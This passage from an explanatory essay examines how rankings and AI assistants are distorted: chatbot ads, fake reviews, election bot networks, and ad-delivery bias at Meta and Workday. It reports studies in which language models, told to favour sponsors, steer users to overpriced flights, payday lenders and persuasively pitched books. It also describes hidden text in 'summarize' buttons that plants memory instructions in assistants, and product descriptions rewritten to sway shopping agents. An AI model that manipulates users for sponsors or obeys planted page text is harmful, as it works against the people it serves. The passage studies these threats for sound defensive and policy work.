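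OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and it puts them below the answer. Its head of advertising lists the company's principles as "answer independence, privacy, and user control", according to the marketing firm Goodie. Google labels the ads shown with its summaries as sponsored, but places some of them inside the summary. An investigator could test OpenAI's promise by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads and comparing how often the answers recommend advertisers. The accounts would need to use the same model, which can be hard to arrange if only paying customers avoid the ads.

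Such a test would show what a company does now, while several experiments in 2026 examined what could happen if a company told its assistant to favour sponsors. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put language models in situations where the company's interests conflicted with the user's, and found that most models favoured the company in many of them. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored flight that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83 percent of trials. When the user had already chosen another option, GPT 5.1 brought up a sponsored one 94 percent of the time.

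Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on twelve models, ten of which anyone can download. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a site that had sponsorship deals with three randomly chosen airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could take a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar one for $500 to $700. The ten downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, ranging from 17 to 81 percent.

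When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, that average fell to 1.0 percent. For the other two, both older OpenAI models, it fell from 53 percent to zero. The models could evidently identify the better flight. But a user has to suspect a problem and know that alternatives exist before she would ask for the table. In another test, a user described money troubles to an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models mentioned such a lender in all 200 trials, and the others did so in 96 percent.

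These results are easy to get wrong. In the first attempt by Maier and colleagues, the model that graded the answers hit its output limit, and they measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7 percent instead of the expected 65 percent or so. GPT-4o also recommended the sponsored flight much less often than in the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. More importantly, the researchers wrote the instructions to favour sponsors themselves, so the experiments show that models often follow such instructions, but not that any owner has given them.

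### What sponsored advice does to people

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether models that recommend sponsored products actually persuade people to choose them. In the experiment, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest, and unmeasured differences in quality could not explain a preference for them.

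| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually promoted, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. If people had chosen at random, 20 percent would have picked a sponsored book, so position alone had little effect and the chatbot's words had a large one. The labels reduced the effect by only 5.7 percentage points, a drop that chance could explain. If this holds for other products, keeping ads out of an assistant's answers protects users much better than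 labelling the ads.

Whether the shoppers were worse off is less clear. Each could keep the book or take $1 instead, and those the chatbot persuaded kept their books about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group. Some people evidently felt misled, but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. The harm could be greater when the sponsored product costs twice as much, as the flights did, or when it is a payday loan.

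### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want to forbid such conflicts instead of relying on labels or on users to notice them. Jack Balkin of Yale has argued since the 2010s that companies that hold people's data and invite their trust should be "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must put the client's interests first. In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a similar duty of loyalty, which would stop companies from designing products that conflict with the interests of people who trust them. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues argued in 2020 that AI assistants should minimize conflicts of interest and disclose those that remain.

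For a ranking, a strict duty would limit what can go into the score. Suppose an assistant uses

score = value to the user + k × profit to the owner.

A ranking system could score each product by its value to the user plus k times what it earns the owner. If one pair of headphones is worth 10 to the user and earns the owner 1, and another is worth 8 and earns 5, the second pair ranks first when 8 + 5k > 10 + k, which means k > 0.5. A loyal owner would have to set k to zero, or at least keep it too small to put a worse product first. A court could ask for the value of k and the tests staff used to choose it, instead of inferring favouritism from the results.

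A strict duty could also forbid rankings that benefit users. In the experiment by Donnelly and his co-authors, rankings weighted partly by profit served shoppers better than a bestseller list. If a retailer could afford to personalize only because of the extra profit, a ban on considering profit might leave its customers with the bestseller list. The owner should have to show that it needs the extra profit to personalize.

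The best-known objection to making companies owe their users a duty of loyalty comes from Lina Khan and David Pozen, writing in 2019, before Khan led the FTC. Most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe a duty of loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that directors who also owed loyalty to users would face contradictory demands whenever a less manipulative product earned less money. A doctor can usually earn a living by treating patients well, but a company funded by advertising earns more the longer it holds people's attention and the more it learns about them. Khan and Pozen also worried that a vague duty would make such companies look trustworthy and weaken the case for breaking them up.

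Balkin answers that shareholders are entitled only to profits the company can make lawfully. Directors may not dump poison in a river to raise the share price, and a law that required loyalty to users would limit them in the same way. Investment firms have shareholders too, and still owe loyalty to the clients whose money they manage. This answers the legal objection well, provided the legislature states clearly that the duty to users comes first. But the financial pressure would remain, and a company might satisfy the wording of the law while looking for other ways to earn from its users.

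OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. That gives the directors more freedom to refuse a ranking that is profitable but works against users. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce this requirement, so a user can't sue under it if her assistant sends her to the more expensive flight.

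## Detecting manipulation of the ranking by outsiders

Outsiders can't rewrite a ranking formula as its owner can, but they can change the data that go into it. A system that learns from clicks treats each click as a sign of interest, whether it comes from a curious shopper or from someone the seller has paid. Suppose 1,000 people have seen a new lamp in a shop's search results and 50 have clicked on it, a rate of 5 percent. If the seller gets 100 fake accounts to view the lamp and click, the rate becomes

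(50 + 100)/(1,000 + 100) = 13.6 percent.

When 100 accounts place fake clicks on a new lamp, it moves up the ranking and more real shoppers see it. Some of them buy it, so part of the advantage can outlast the fake clicks. The same 100 accounts would hardly help an established lamp with 100,000 views and 5,000 clicks, because its click rate would rise only from 5 to 5.1 percent. Manipulation is therefore easiest where the system has little genuine data.

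To show that manipulation has harmed users, an investigator has to establish that the behaviour was fake and that it changed what real people saw. Evidence of fake behaviour is much more common than evidence that it changed what people saw.

### The market for fake Amazon reviews

Researchers usually have to guess which reviews are fake. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) instead uses direct observation of sellers buying them. Sellers used private Facebook groups to recruit people who would buy a product on Amazon, give it five stars and then get their money back. In 2020, about 23 such groups were active on an average day, with around 16,000 members each. From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants in these groups identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers.

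The researchers then tracked those products on Amazon and compared them with similar products for which they had not seen sellers buying reviews. The percentages below are converted from their statistical estimates.

| Outcome after recruiting began | First two weeks | Following weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of new reviews | +0.11 stars | No clear change |
| Number of reviews per week | +56% | +38% |
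| Position number in search results (lower is better) | −34% | −35% |
| Sales rank number (lower means more sales) | −23% | −22% |

A product whose position number fell by 34 percent would move from 30th place to about 20th. Products kept their better positions much longer than their better ratings. Two months after sellers stopped recruiting, the improvement in position had not substantially reversed, although sales had fallen.

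Sellers also advertised more and cut prices slightly during these weeks, so the reviews may not explain the whole change. Amazon unintentionally provided a better test when it deleted many reviews over a short period. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletion got no boost in ratings but otherwise behaved like the rest. Compared with them, sellers who kept their fake reviews sold significantly more.

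Sherry He and colleagues found little support for the idea that fake reviews help shoppers the way advertising can. Some economists have argued that they could, if the sellers who buy them mostly have good new products that nobody has noticed yet. But only 17 of the products studied were in their first week on Amazon when their sellers began recruiting fake reviewers. After the recruiting ended, ratings fell below their starting level and the share of one-star reviews rose, even among new products. Ratings are an imperfect measure of shoppers' welfare, but a rise in one-star reviews is hard to explain if buyers got what they expected.

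Sellers of poor products also recover the cost of fake reviews more easily. Suppose two products both sell for $25, but one costs $15 to make and the other $20. Each fake review costs the seller about $19 for the first product and $24 for the second, covering the product itself, Amazon's commission, sales tax and a payment fee. After commission, a genuine sale earns $8 on the first and $3 on the second. The first seller needs 2.4 extra sales to recover the cost of a review, and the second needs 8.1.

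### Altered training data

False behaviour can also change the prediction model itself. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that a model learns something it would not have learned from genuine data. The false records can affect recommendations to people who never interacted with the accounts that created them.

In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) simulated a well-meant manipulation of a ranking with data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. They trained a small language model on the records of 85,238 users to choose two of four young-adult books for each reader. They then altered the data as if readers of popular books had agreed to support ten little-known writers. In the altered data, 80 percent of those readers added one of the writers' new books to their lists, along with some of the writers' earlier work.

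When the alternatives came from very popular authors, the original model recommended Matthew Crow's book to one of the 15 test readers who had listed it, while the models trained on altered data recommended it to all 15. Results for the other nine authors were similar, though each had only 10 to 26 such readers.

The share of test readers who got at least one suitable book fell by no more than 0.2 percent, so a company checking only this figure would probably not notice that anyone had changed the data. The measure is lenient, since choosing two of the four books at random would include a suitable one 83 percent of the time. The simulation also assumed that most readers of popular books cooperated, which few attackers could arrange, and the researchers didn't test smaller groups.

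### Coordinated accounts in Romania's election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. The Constitutional Court annulled the result in December. Romanian authorities gave the European Commission documents describing massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok, amplified by bots, according to Dumitrescu's *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover*. Declassified intelligence documents also alleged that paid influencers had supported Georgescu's account, according to TRT Global's *Еврокомиссия устроила облаву на TikTok*.

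TikTok provided the most specific figure in 2025, when it reported a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a provider of fake engagement, that had tried to promote Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR with mass comments. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) dates this activity to December 2024, after the first round. That may be when TikTok found the network rather than when it began, but the figure alone doesn't show that these accounts helped Georgescu win in November.

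It is also unclear who was behind the campaign. According to a US House committee report described in *Comisia Europeană* (Dima, 2026), TikTok told the Commission it had found no evidence of a coordinated Russian campaign for Georgescu. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, replied that the report reflected only part of TikTok's answer and that the annulment rested on assessments by Romania's security institutions. None of these parties was neutral. TikTok was defending its conduct, the committee was accusing the Commission of pressing platforms to censor political speech, and Dan was defending his country's institutions.

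Apparently no public estimate exists of how much the network changed TikTok's recommendations. Thousands of comments might have led the system to show Georgescu's videos to many more people, or TikTok might have filtered out most of the comments. An audit account could have recorded what TikTok recommended during the campaign, but not what it would have recommended without the comments.

The Commission opened its case against TikTok on 17 December 2024 and was still investigating almost two years later, according to Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*. It is examining how TikTok's recommendation systems dealt with artificial amplification, coordinated manipulation and automated accounts. HotNews' *Comisia Europeană continuă să „adune date” privind interferența TikTok în alegerile anulate* reports that the Commission has also ordered TikTok to keep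 its data on the annulled election and on the repeat vote in May 2025. If the records are complete enough, TikTok could still rerun its ranking without the network's comments.

### Text planted for AI assistants

An AI assistant that reads web pages can mistake a sentence on a page for an instruction from the user, because its language model receives the page and the user's request in the same form. Older ranking systems don't have this weakness. A seller can exploit it by adding text to a page, without creating any fake accounts.

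Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes a form of manipulation that affects later conversations. Many websites have a button that prompts the visitor's AI assistant to summarize the page. Microsoft found that some of these buttons also contained hidden instructions to remember the company that ran the website as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Someone might click such a button on a clinic's website in March, ask her assistant about back pain in May, and get a recommendation for that clinic without knowing why.

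Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different texts of this kind from 31 companies in links that people had received by email. All 31 were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security software. The researchers counted attempts, whether or not they worked. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot. The company sells both assistants and security products, so it has reasons to stress both the danger and its own defences.

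Users can partly protect themselves by checking what their assistant has stored about them and deleting anything they don't recognize. But they have to suspect a problem first, and they may mistake a planted note that a clinic is trustworthy for something they once said.

### How position and wording sway shopping agents

A seller can also influence an assistant through an ordinary product description, without hidden instructions. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* and let AI agents choose from eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken.

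If eight products are identical, each should get 12.5 percent of an agent's choices. The researchers' fitted model implies these shares for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all preferred products in the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the preference remained when they received a plain list instead of a picture of the page. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price, so the preference could cost users a lot.

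Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In 18 of the 24 combinations of product type and model, the change could have been due to chance, but in the other six the gains were large, up to 24 points for a phone cover.

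The product stayed the same, so these gains didn't come from better quality. Not every rewrite is manipulation, though, because a clearer description can help an agent find what its user needs. To tell the difference, an investigator would have to ask users which product they would have chosen with full information, but the experiment had no real users.

Position and wording may also reinforce each other. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which manipulated text works best on products that the agent notices easily. The simulation assumes that such text keeps only 30 percent of its effect in the least visible positions, a figure not measured from agents in use. If real agents behave this way, a shop that sells its top positions also makes its sellers' manipulative descriptions more effective.

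Test results for one agent may not hold after its model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row.

### Signs of false behaviour

Investigators often start by looking for sudden bursts of engagement, because people who buy it usually want it quickly. But ordinary variation also produces bursts. If a product gets six reviews a week on average and the reviews arrive independently, it will get twelve or more in about 2 percent of weeks. In a shop with 100,000 such products, about 2,000 would look suspicious every week without anyone cheating. A television programme that mentions a product can cause an even bigger jump.

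Patterns that accounts share are often more revealing. Suppose two accounts have each reviewed 20 products out of a million. If they chose at random, the expected overlap would be 0.0004 products, so an overlap of five would be very hard to explain by chance. It could still be innocent, since two fans of the same author may review the same books. Shared wording can also be a clue. Every text in Microsoft's collection contained an instruction for the assistant to remember something or to trust a company in future, so security staff can search for such phrases until companies change their wording.

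The content of a single review is weaker evidence of manipulation than people might expect. Among the products that He and colleagues studied, the reviews Amazon deleted were longer than the others and had more photos, and 98 percent came from verified purchases. Recruited reviewers actually buy the product, and sellers want their reviews to look convincing. A rule that gave more weight to long reviews with photos would therefore have favoured the kind of review that Amazon most often removed.

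To find out whether suspicious behaviour affected users, the owner can remove it from the data and run the ranking again:

effect of suspect data = position without them − position with them.

If a video ranks 10th but drops to 50th when the ranking is recalculated without the suspect accounts, those accounts raised it by 40 places. This measures their influence but can't show that they were fake, because removing a singer's 500 most enthusiastic genuine fans would also push her videos down.

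The calculation can also miss part of the effect. Suppose a shop ranks lamps by their number of clicks. A lamp with 50 genuine clicks gets 100 fake ones, moves up, and attracts another 80 from real shoppers who notice it there. Deleting the fake clicks leaves 130, so the lamp still benefits from the manipulation. This may partly explain why products on Amazon kept their better search positions after their sellers stopped buying reviews.

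### Why most flagged accounts can be genuine

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a platform's million accounts is fake, and its detector catches 95 percent of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine ones. It would flag 950 fake accounts and 9,990 genuine ones.

| Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fake | 950 | 50 |
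| 999,000 genuine | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The share of flagged accounts that are fake is

950/(950 + 9,990) = 8.7 percent.

If the platform banned every flagged account, it would remove more than ten genuine accounts for each fake one. This base-rate problem arises even with a decent detector, because genuine accounts are so common that 1 percent of them far outnumber all the fakes.

The same detector's flags are much more reliable where fakes are more common. If one in five of the 1,000 accounts that commented on a suspicious video is fake, the detector will flag 190 fake accounts and 8 genuine ones, so 96 percent of its flags will be right. This is a good reason to start with a suspicious item and look at the accounts around it.

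A second test also helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If both tests were equally accurate, requiring both to flag an account would raise the share of flags that are correct across the whole platform from 9 to 90 percent. In practice, tests often make the same mistakes. For example, members of a genuine fan club who all vote on one evening would look suspicious both for their timing and for what they have in common.

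The two error rates are hard to measure because investigators need accounts or reviews that they already know to be fake or genuine. Amazon deleted about 43 percent of the reviews on the products that He and colleagues followed, but this isn't the detector's success rate, since the products had genuine reviews too. Records of sellers recruiting reviewers could help measure that rate, because they don't depend on the detector.

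Since many flags are wrong, the response should depend on how strong the evidence is. A platform can stop counting a flagged account's clicks in the ranking while it investigates. If the flag is wrong, the user loses a little influence over what others see, but she keeps her account.

### When users act together to correct a feed

Some real people deliberately behave in ways that don't match their own tastes. On TikTok, groups of users have encouraged each other to like and comment on videos by creators they believe the algorithm suppresses. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Coordinated support of this kind would look like a paid campaign to a detector, because in both cases many accounts suddenly support an item that most of them had never shown any interest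 in.

Fedorova and colleagues also worked out mathematically when such action helps. The recommendation system in their model simplifies a large table of ratings by keeping only its strongest patterns. If a small group's tastes have nothing in common with the majority's, the system may ignore those tastes entirely and recommend popular items that the group doesn't want.

Suppose 100 popular books each have 100 fans, who rate their own favourite 5 and ignore the rest. Another ten people like only one rare book and rate it 5. The strength of a pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings:

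popular book = √(100 × 5²) = 50

rare book = √(10 × 5²) = 16.

If the system keeps only patterns stronger than 30, it will recommend popular books to the ten fans of the rare one. Now suppose one fan of each popular book agrees to rate the rare book 4. Its strength becomes roughly

√(10 × 5² + 100 × 4²) = 43,

so the system keeps the pattern and recommends the rare book to the ten people who want it. The 100 helpers still get their own favourites, because they rated those higher. Nobody is worse off, and ten people are better off.

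The strategy fails if too few people join. With 40 helpers, the strength would be just under 30 and the recommendations would stay the same. It can also backfire if the helpers exaggerate. If they rated the rare book above their own favourites, the system would start recommending it to them. Fedorova and colleagues show how to calculate a safe rating, but users would have to estimate the information it requires about everyone's tastes. They also show that the strategy can work when tastes partly overlap.

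In Fedorova and colleagues' model, the owner also benefits if it values engagement, because the helpers add ratings they would not otherwise have given. But the model assumes that the helpers choose a book somebody wants. Fedorova and colleagues leave open what happens when bots use the same approach.

The two kinds of campaign can look alike in the data, so an owner needs other evidence to tell them apart. Real people using one account each have a better claim to influence the ranking than a company using thousands of accounts. But real users can also organize to bury a rival's work, so the owner should check how a campaign affects everyone else. The owner can ask people who received the promoted item whether they wanted it, and compare their answers with answers about the item it replaced. By this test, the campaign for the rare book helps users even though the ratings are insincere.

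### When the owner shares responsibility

The owner of a ranking system can't prevent manipulation that it has no reasonable way of detecting. But if it could have found and removed the false data with acceptable effort and expense, a ranking without that data was a feasible alternative. If that ranking would have served users better, the owner shares responsibility for serving them worse.

Amazon's record is mixed by this standard. He and colleagues considered its deletions well targeted, but the deletions came more than 100 days late on average, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted no more than six days. Many shoppers would have bought the product before the fake reviews disappeared. The researchers also saw no sign that Amazon lowered the search position of products whose reviews it had deleted. A shop benefits in the long term from reviews that people trust, but it also earns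 a commission on every sale that a fake review brings in.

Facebook shared responsibility because it hosted the groups. It occasionally deleted some of them, but new ones soon appeared, and the researchers could find them with a simple Facebook search.

The European Commission's case against TikTok under European law similarly concerns whether the company properly assessed and reduced the risk of manipulation, so the Commission doesn't have to prove who organized the campaign for Georgescu. TikTok has since promised to detect and label political accounts better, and it added 120 experts to its team for the May 2025 vote. These changes suggest that TikTok could have done more in 2024, but they don't suggest that doing more would have changed the result.

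Companies that make AI assistants decide whether text from a web page can change what the assistant remembers. Microsoft says it filters known kinds of planted instructions, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets users see what Copilot has stored. A company that let any web page change an assistant's memory without asking the user would be partly to blame for the recommendations that resulted.

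He and colleagues suggest that Amazon could also use search position to control fake reviews, for instance by moving offenders down. This would remove the advantage that offenders now keep after the reviews are gone, but it would also give dishonest sellers a new way to harm competitors. They now have little reason to buy reviews for a competitor. If suspicious praise led to a penalty, a seller could buy five-star reviews for a rival's lamp and wait for Amazon to push it down. Before imposing a penalty, Amazon would therefore need evidence that the product's own seller had arranged the reviews, such as a record of that seller recruiting people to write them.

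## Weighing these harms against algorithmic bias

A regulator who can run only one investigation might have to choose between a feed that wastes a little of every user's time and a job site that shows its best vacancies mostly to men. The job site has algorithmic bias, but the feed treats everyone alike, so it would pass a test for bias however much time it wasted. To choose sensibly, the regulator has to judge how good the evidence for each kind of harm usually is, and whether a large loss for a few people matters more than a small loss for many.

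### How investigators measure bias

Bias can affect the people who appear in a ranking as well as those who read it. Suppose a recruiter's search returns ten equally qualified candidates, five women and five men. Recruiters open each profile in the top half of the list 40 percent of the time and each one in the bottom half 10 percent. If four of the women are in the bottom half, recruiters will open the average woman's profile 16 percent of the time and the average man's 34 percent. The recruiter is the user here, and she may be happy with the list. The comparison shows bias only if the candidates really are equally qualified, which is hard to establish.

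A ranking can also serve some groups of users worse than others. If English speakers finish 80 percent of the songs a music service recommends and Welsh speakers finish 60 percent, the service probably has less information about Welsh speakers' tastes. This comparison is only as reliable as its measure of interest, and people sometimes let a dull song play because they are busy.

For ads, investigators compare the people who saw an ad with those who could have seen it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses. Meta calls the result "variance", though it isn't the variance of statistics textbooks. For gender,

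variance = ½ × (|men's eligible share − men's actual share| + |women's eligible share − women's actual share|).

A group's eligible share is its share of all the ad views on Meta over the past 30 days among people who fit the advertiser's criteria. Suppose each gender's eligible share is 50 percent, but men account for 40 percent of an ad's views and women for 60 percent. Then

variance = ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1,

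so a tenth of the ad's views would have to go to men instead of women. This baseline takes people's habits as given. If the women in an audience rarely open Facebook, their eligible share is small, and an ad can score a perfect zero while reaching few of them.

### Facebook's job and housing ads in 2019

An advertiser chooses who may see an ad, and the platform chooses which of those people do. Public debate had mostly been about advertisers who excluded people by race or gender. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the platform's part by running their own ads on Facebook. They advertised eleven kinds of job, with five pictures for each, to an audience meant to have equal numbers of Black and white people. The ads ran at the same time with the same budget, so they all faced the same competition from other advertisers.

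In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white. The audience was 85 percent women for supermarket cashier jobs and 75 percent Black for taxi driver jobs. For housing ads, it was about 27 percent white for luxury rentals and 49 percent white for cheap houses.

To find out whether Facebook was responding to people's clicks or classifying the ads itself, the researchers made pictures of stereotypically male and female subjects almost completely transparent, so that users saw only a white square. Across the United States, the audience for the invisible "male" pictures was still about 60 percent men, compared with about 45 percent for the "female" ones. Software had evidently classified the pictures, because people had nothing to react to.

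An ad's budget also affected who saw it. The audience for identical ads was more than 55 percent men when the budget was very low and less than 45 percent men when it was high, apparently because other advertisers bid more for women's attention. The auction can therefore skew an ad's audience without any prediction about what people like.

Ali and colleagues spent a little over $8,500 on ads they had written themselves, so their figures don't show how skewed ordinary job ads were. They also don't consider every skew unfair, and few people would mind if cosmetics ads mostly reached women. The experiment didn't measure how many women would have applied for lumber jobs, and most users may have preferred the ads Facebook picked for them. But a woman who wants a lumber job loses a chance she never knew about. She could buy a newspaper aimed at other readers, but she can't easily see the ads Facebook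 shows to men.

### What changed after the 2022 settlement

The American government sued Meta over housing ads in June 2022, and they settled at once. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* lists the terms. Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed. It also stopped using one of its audience-building tools for housing ads, built a Variance Reduction System to correct their delivery, and accepted court oversight until 27 June 2026. Meta voluntarily extended the Variance Reduction System to job and credit ads.

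The system measures an ad's variance while the ad runs and adjusts the bids Meta makes for the advertiser. If too few men have seen the ad, it bids more for views likely to reduce the variance. The system doesn't receive any individual's race or gender, and Meta estimates race for the overall figures from surnames and zip codes. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, 91.7 percent must have a variance below 10 percent by gender, and 81 percent by race.

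Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads, one with the correction and one without. They switched the correction on by labelling ads for other things, such as golf or hair products, as housing ads. In the 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10 percent for every uncorrected ad and for none of the corrected ones. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares and estimated them from the average of the corrected ads, which those ads would tend to lie close to anyway.

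On average, the correction also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82 percent and raised the cost of reaching them by 12.02 percent. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, fewer people in both groups saw the corrected version. This is levelling down, in which a gap shrinks because the better-placed group loses and the other group gains nothing. If the ad had been for flats, Meta's measure would have shown an improvement even though fewer people in both groups saw the ad.

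At least part of this loss was avoidable. When Imana and colleagues split the ad's budget instead, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

Meta's voluntary correction seems much weaker than the one the settlement requires. With a housing label, which triggers the required correction, the hair product ad reached an audience that was 43 to 44 percent Black. With a job or credit label, which triggers the voluntary one, the audience was 55 to 60 percent Black, close to the 60 to 65 percent reached with no correction.

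The settlement's targets leave other gaps. They count views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. They also count every ad equally, whatever its size. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19 percent got 79 percent of the views. If housing ads are similar, Meta could leave the largest ones uncorrected and still meet its target for race. Imana and colleagues don't claim Meta does this, but they recommend that the outside reviewer, whom Meta pays, check for it.

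### Job applicants and Workday's software

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 over software that employers use to screen applicants. He is Black, over 40 and disabled, and he says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* cites the company's figure of almost a million applications processed a day in 2024. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to.

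Workday maintains that employers make the hiring decisions. According to a summary by the law firm Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court declined to treat Workday as an employment agency. But the court found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, which would make Workday their agent.

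In May 2025, the court let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the test for this step a "low bar". People of that age who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to BriefGlance's *AI on Trial* (2026). HR Dive reports that Workday has also argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, citing two federal appeals courts that agree.

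Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, found that an order of 6 March 2026 changed little, though some news reports treated it as important. On 22 June, Lin again let most of the case continue, including claims under California law and the federal disability law. She rejected Workday's objection that California's law shouldn't apply to a Texan seeking a job in Texas, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. She also kept the claim that the software relies on "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which could count against people who have been ill. Workday denies the allegations and says its software looks only at qualifications.

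None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminates. As Bussing explains, a court ruling on a motion to dismiss decides whether the plaintiff would have a legal claim if everything in the complaint were true. Mobley's rejections are weak evidence by themselves. An applicant with a 3 percent chance of getting past the first stage each time has about a 5 percent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of failing 100 times in a row, so this will happen to many applicants through bad luck. Workday's records would be better evidence if they showed how often the software advanced people of different ages with similar qualifications.

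### A feed that harms everyone and a feed that harms a few

Two hypothetical feeds, System A and System B, have 1,000 users each. Compared with a newest-first feed, System A adds 10 minutes of use a day that each user later regrets. System B adds 40 such minutes a day for each of the 100 members of one group and none for the other 900 users.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| People who lose time | 1,000 | 100 |
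| Regretted minutes for each of them | 10 | 40 |
| Total regretted minutes | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Gap between the groups | 0 | 40 |

System A has no bias, but it wastes two and a half times as much time as System B. An investigator can't predict the total time wasted from the bias, or the bias from the total, and so has to measure both.

If only the total matters, A is worse. But the fortieth lost minute may hurt more than the first, because ten minutes might come out of idle time and 40 out of sleep. Suppose each doubling of a person's loss makes it k times as bad. Going from 10 minutes to 40 takes two doublings, and B has a tenth as many victims, so B is worse when

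k × k > 10, or k > 3.2.

A doubled loss would have to be more than three times as bad, which is possible but steep.

John Rawls, an American political philosopher, argued that a society should arrange its basic institutions to benefit the people who are worst off. He wasn't writing about feeds, but by that principle B would be worse, because its worst-off users lose 40 minutes instead of 10. B would still be worse even if A had a million users, which is hard to accept when the losses are this small.

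Even someone who objects to the gap itself has a strong reason not to judge a system by the gap alone. B's owner could close it by wasting 40 minutes of everyone's time, which would raise the total to 40,000 minutes and make nobody better off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The experiment with Meta's ads suggests that the problem isn't only theoretical.

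In a third feed, System C, 100 people also lose 40 minutes each, but they are spread evenly across all groups. The individual and total losses are the same as in B, without the gap between groups. Anyone who thinks B is worse than C has to explain why the group matters. The best explanation is that losses accumulate. If the same group also sees fewer ads for good jobs and homes, its members lose out repeatedly, while the people harmed by C may do well elsewhere. People may also resent a loss more when it follows from their race or sex. If neither is true of the group in B, it is hard to see why B would be worse than C.

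On these figures, A is probably the worse feed, because ten minutes a day comes to 61 hours a year for each of a thousand people. The answer would be different if B's victims lost a job or a home, because no plausible amount of wasted time would do comparable harm to any one user of A.

### When a feed is biased and works against its users

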